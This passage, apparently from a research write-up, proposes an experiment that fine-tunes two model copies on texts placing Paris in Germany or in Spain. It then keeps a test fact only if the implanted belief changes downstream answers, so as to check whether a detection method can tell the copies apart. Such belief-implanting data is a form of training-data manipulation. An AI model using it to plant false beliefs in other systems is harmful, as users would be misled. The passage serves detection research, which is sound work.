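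Experimenters could narrow this down by checking the edit's consequences first. For example, they could train one copy of a model on varied texts that place Paris in Germany, and another on texts that place it in Spain. Both copies should answer "No" when asked whether Paris is in France, while the original answers "Yes". The experimenters would then ask each copy what language is spoken in Paris, and keep this fact for the test only if the first answers German and the second Spanish. If a method still couldn't distinguish the two copies after each such fact had been checked, it would have failed on facts that demonstrably affect each copy's reasoning.
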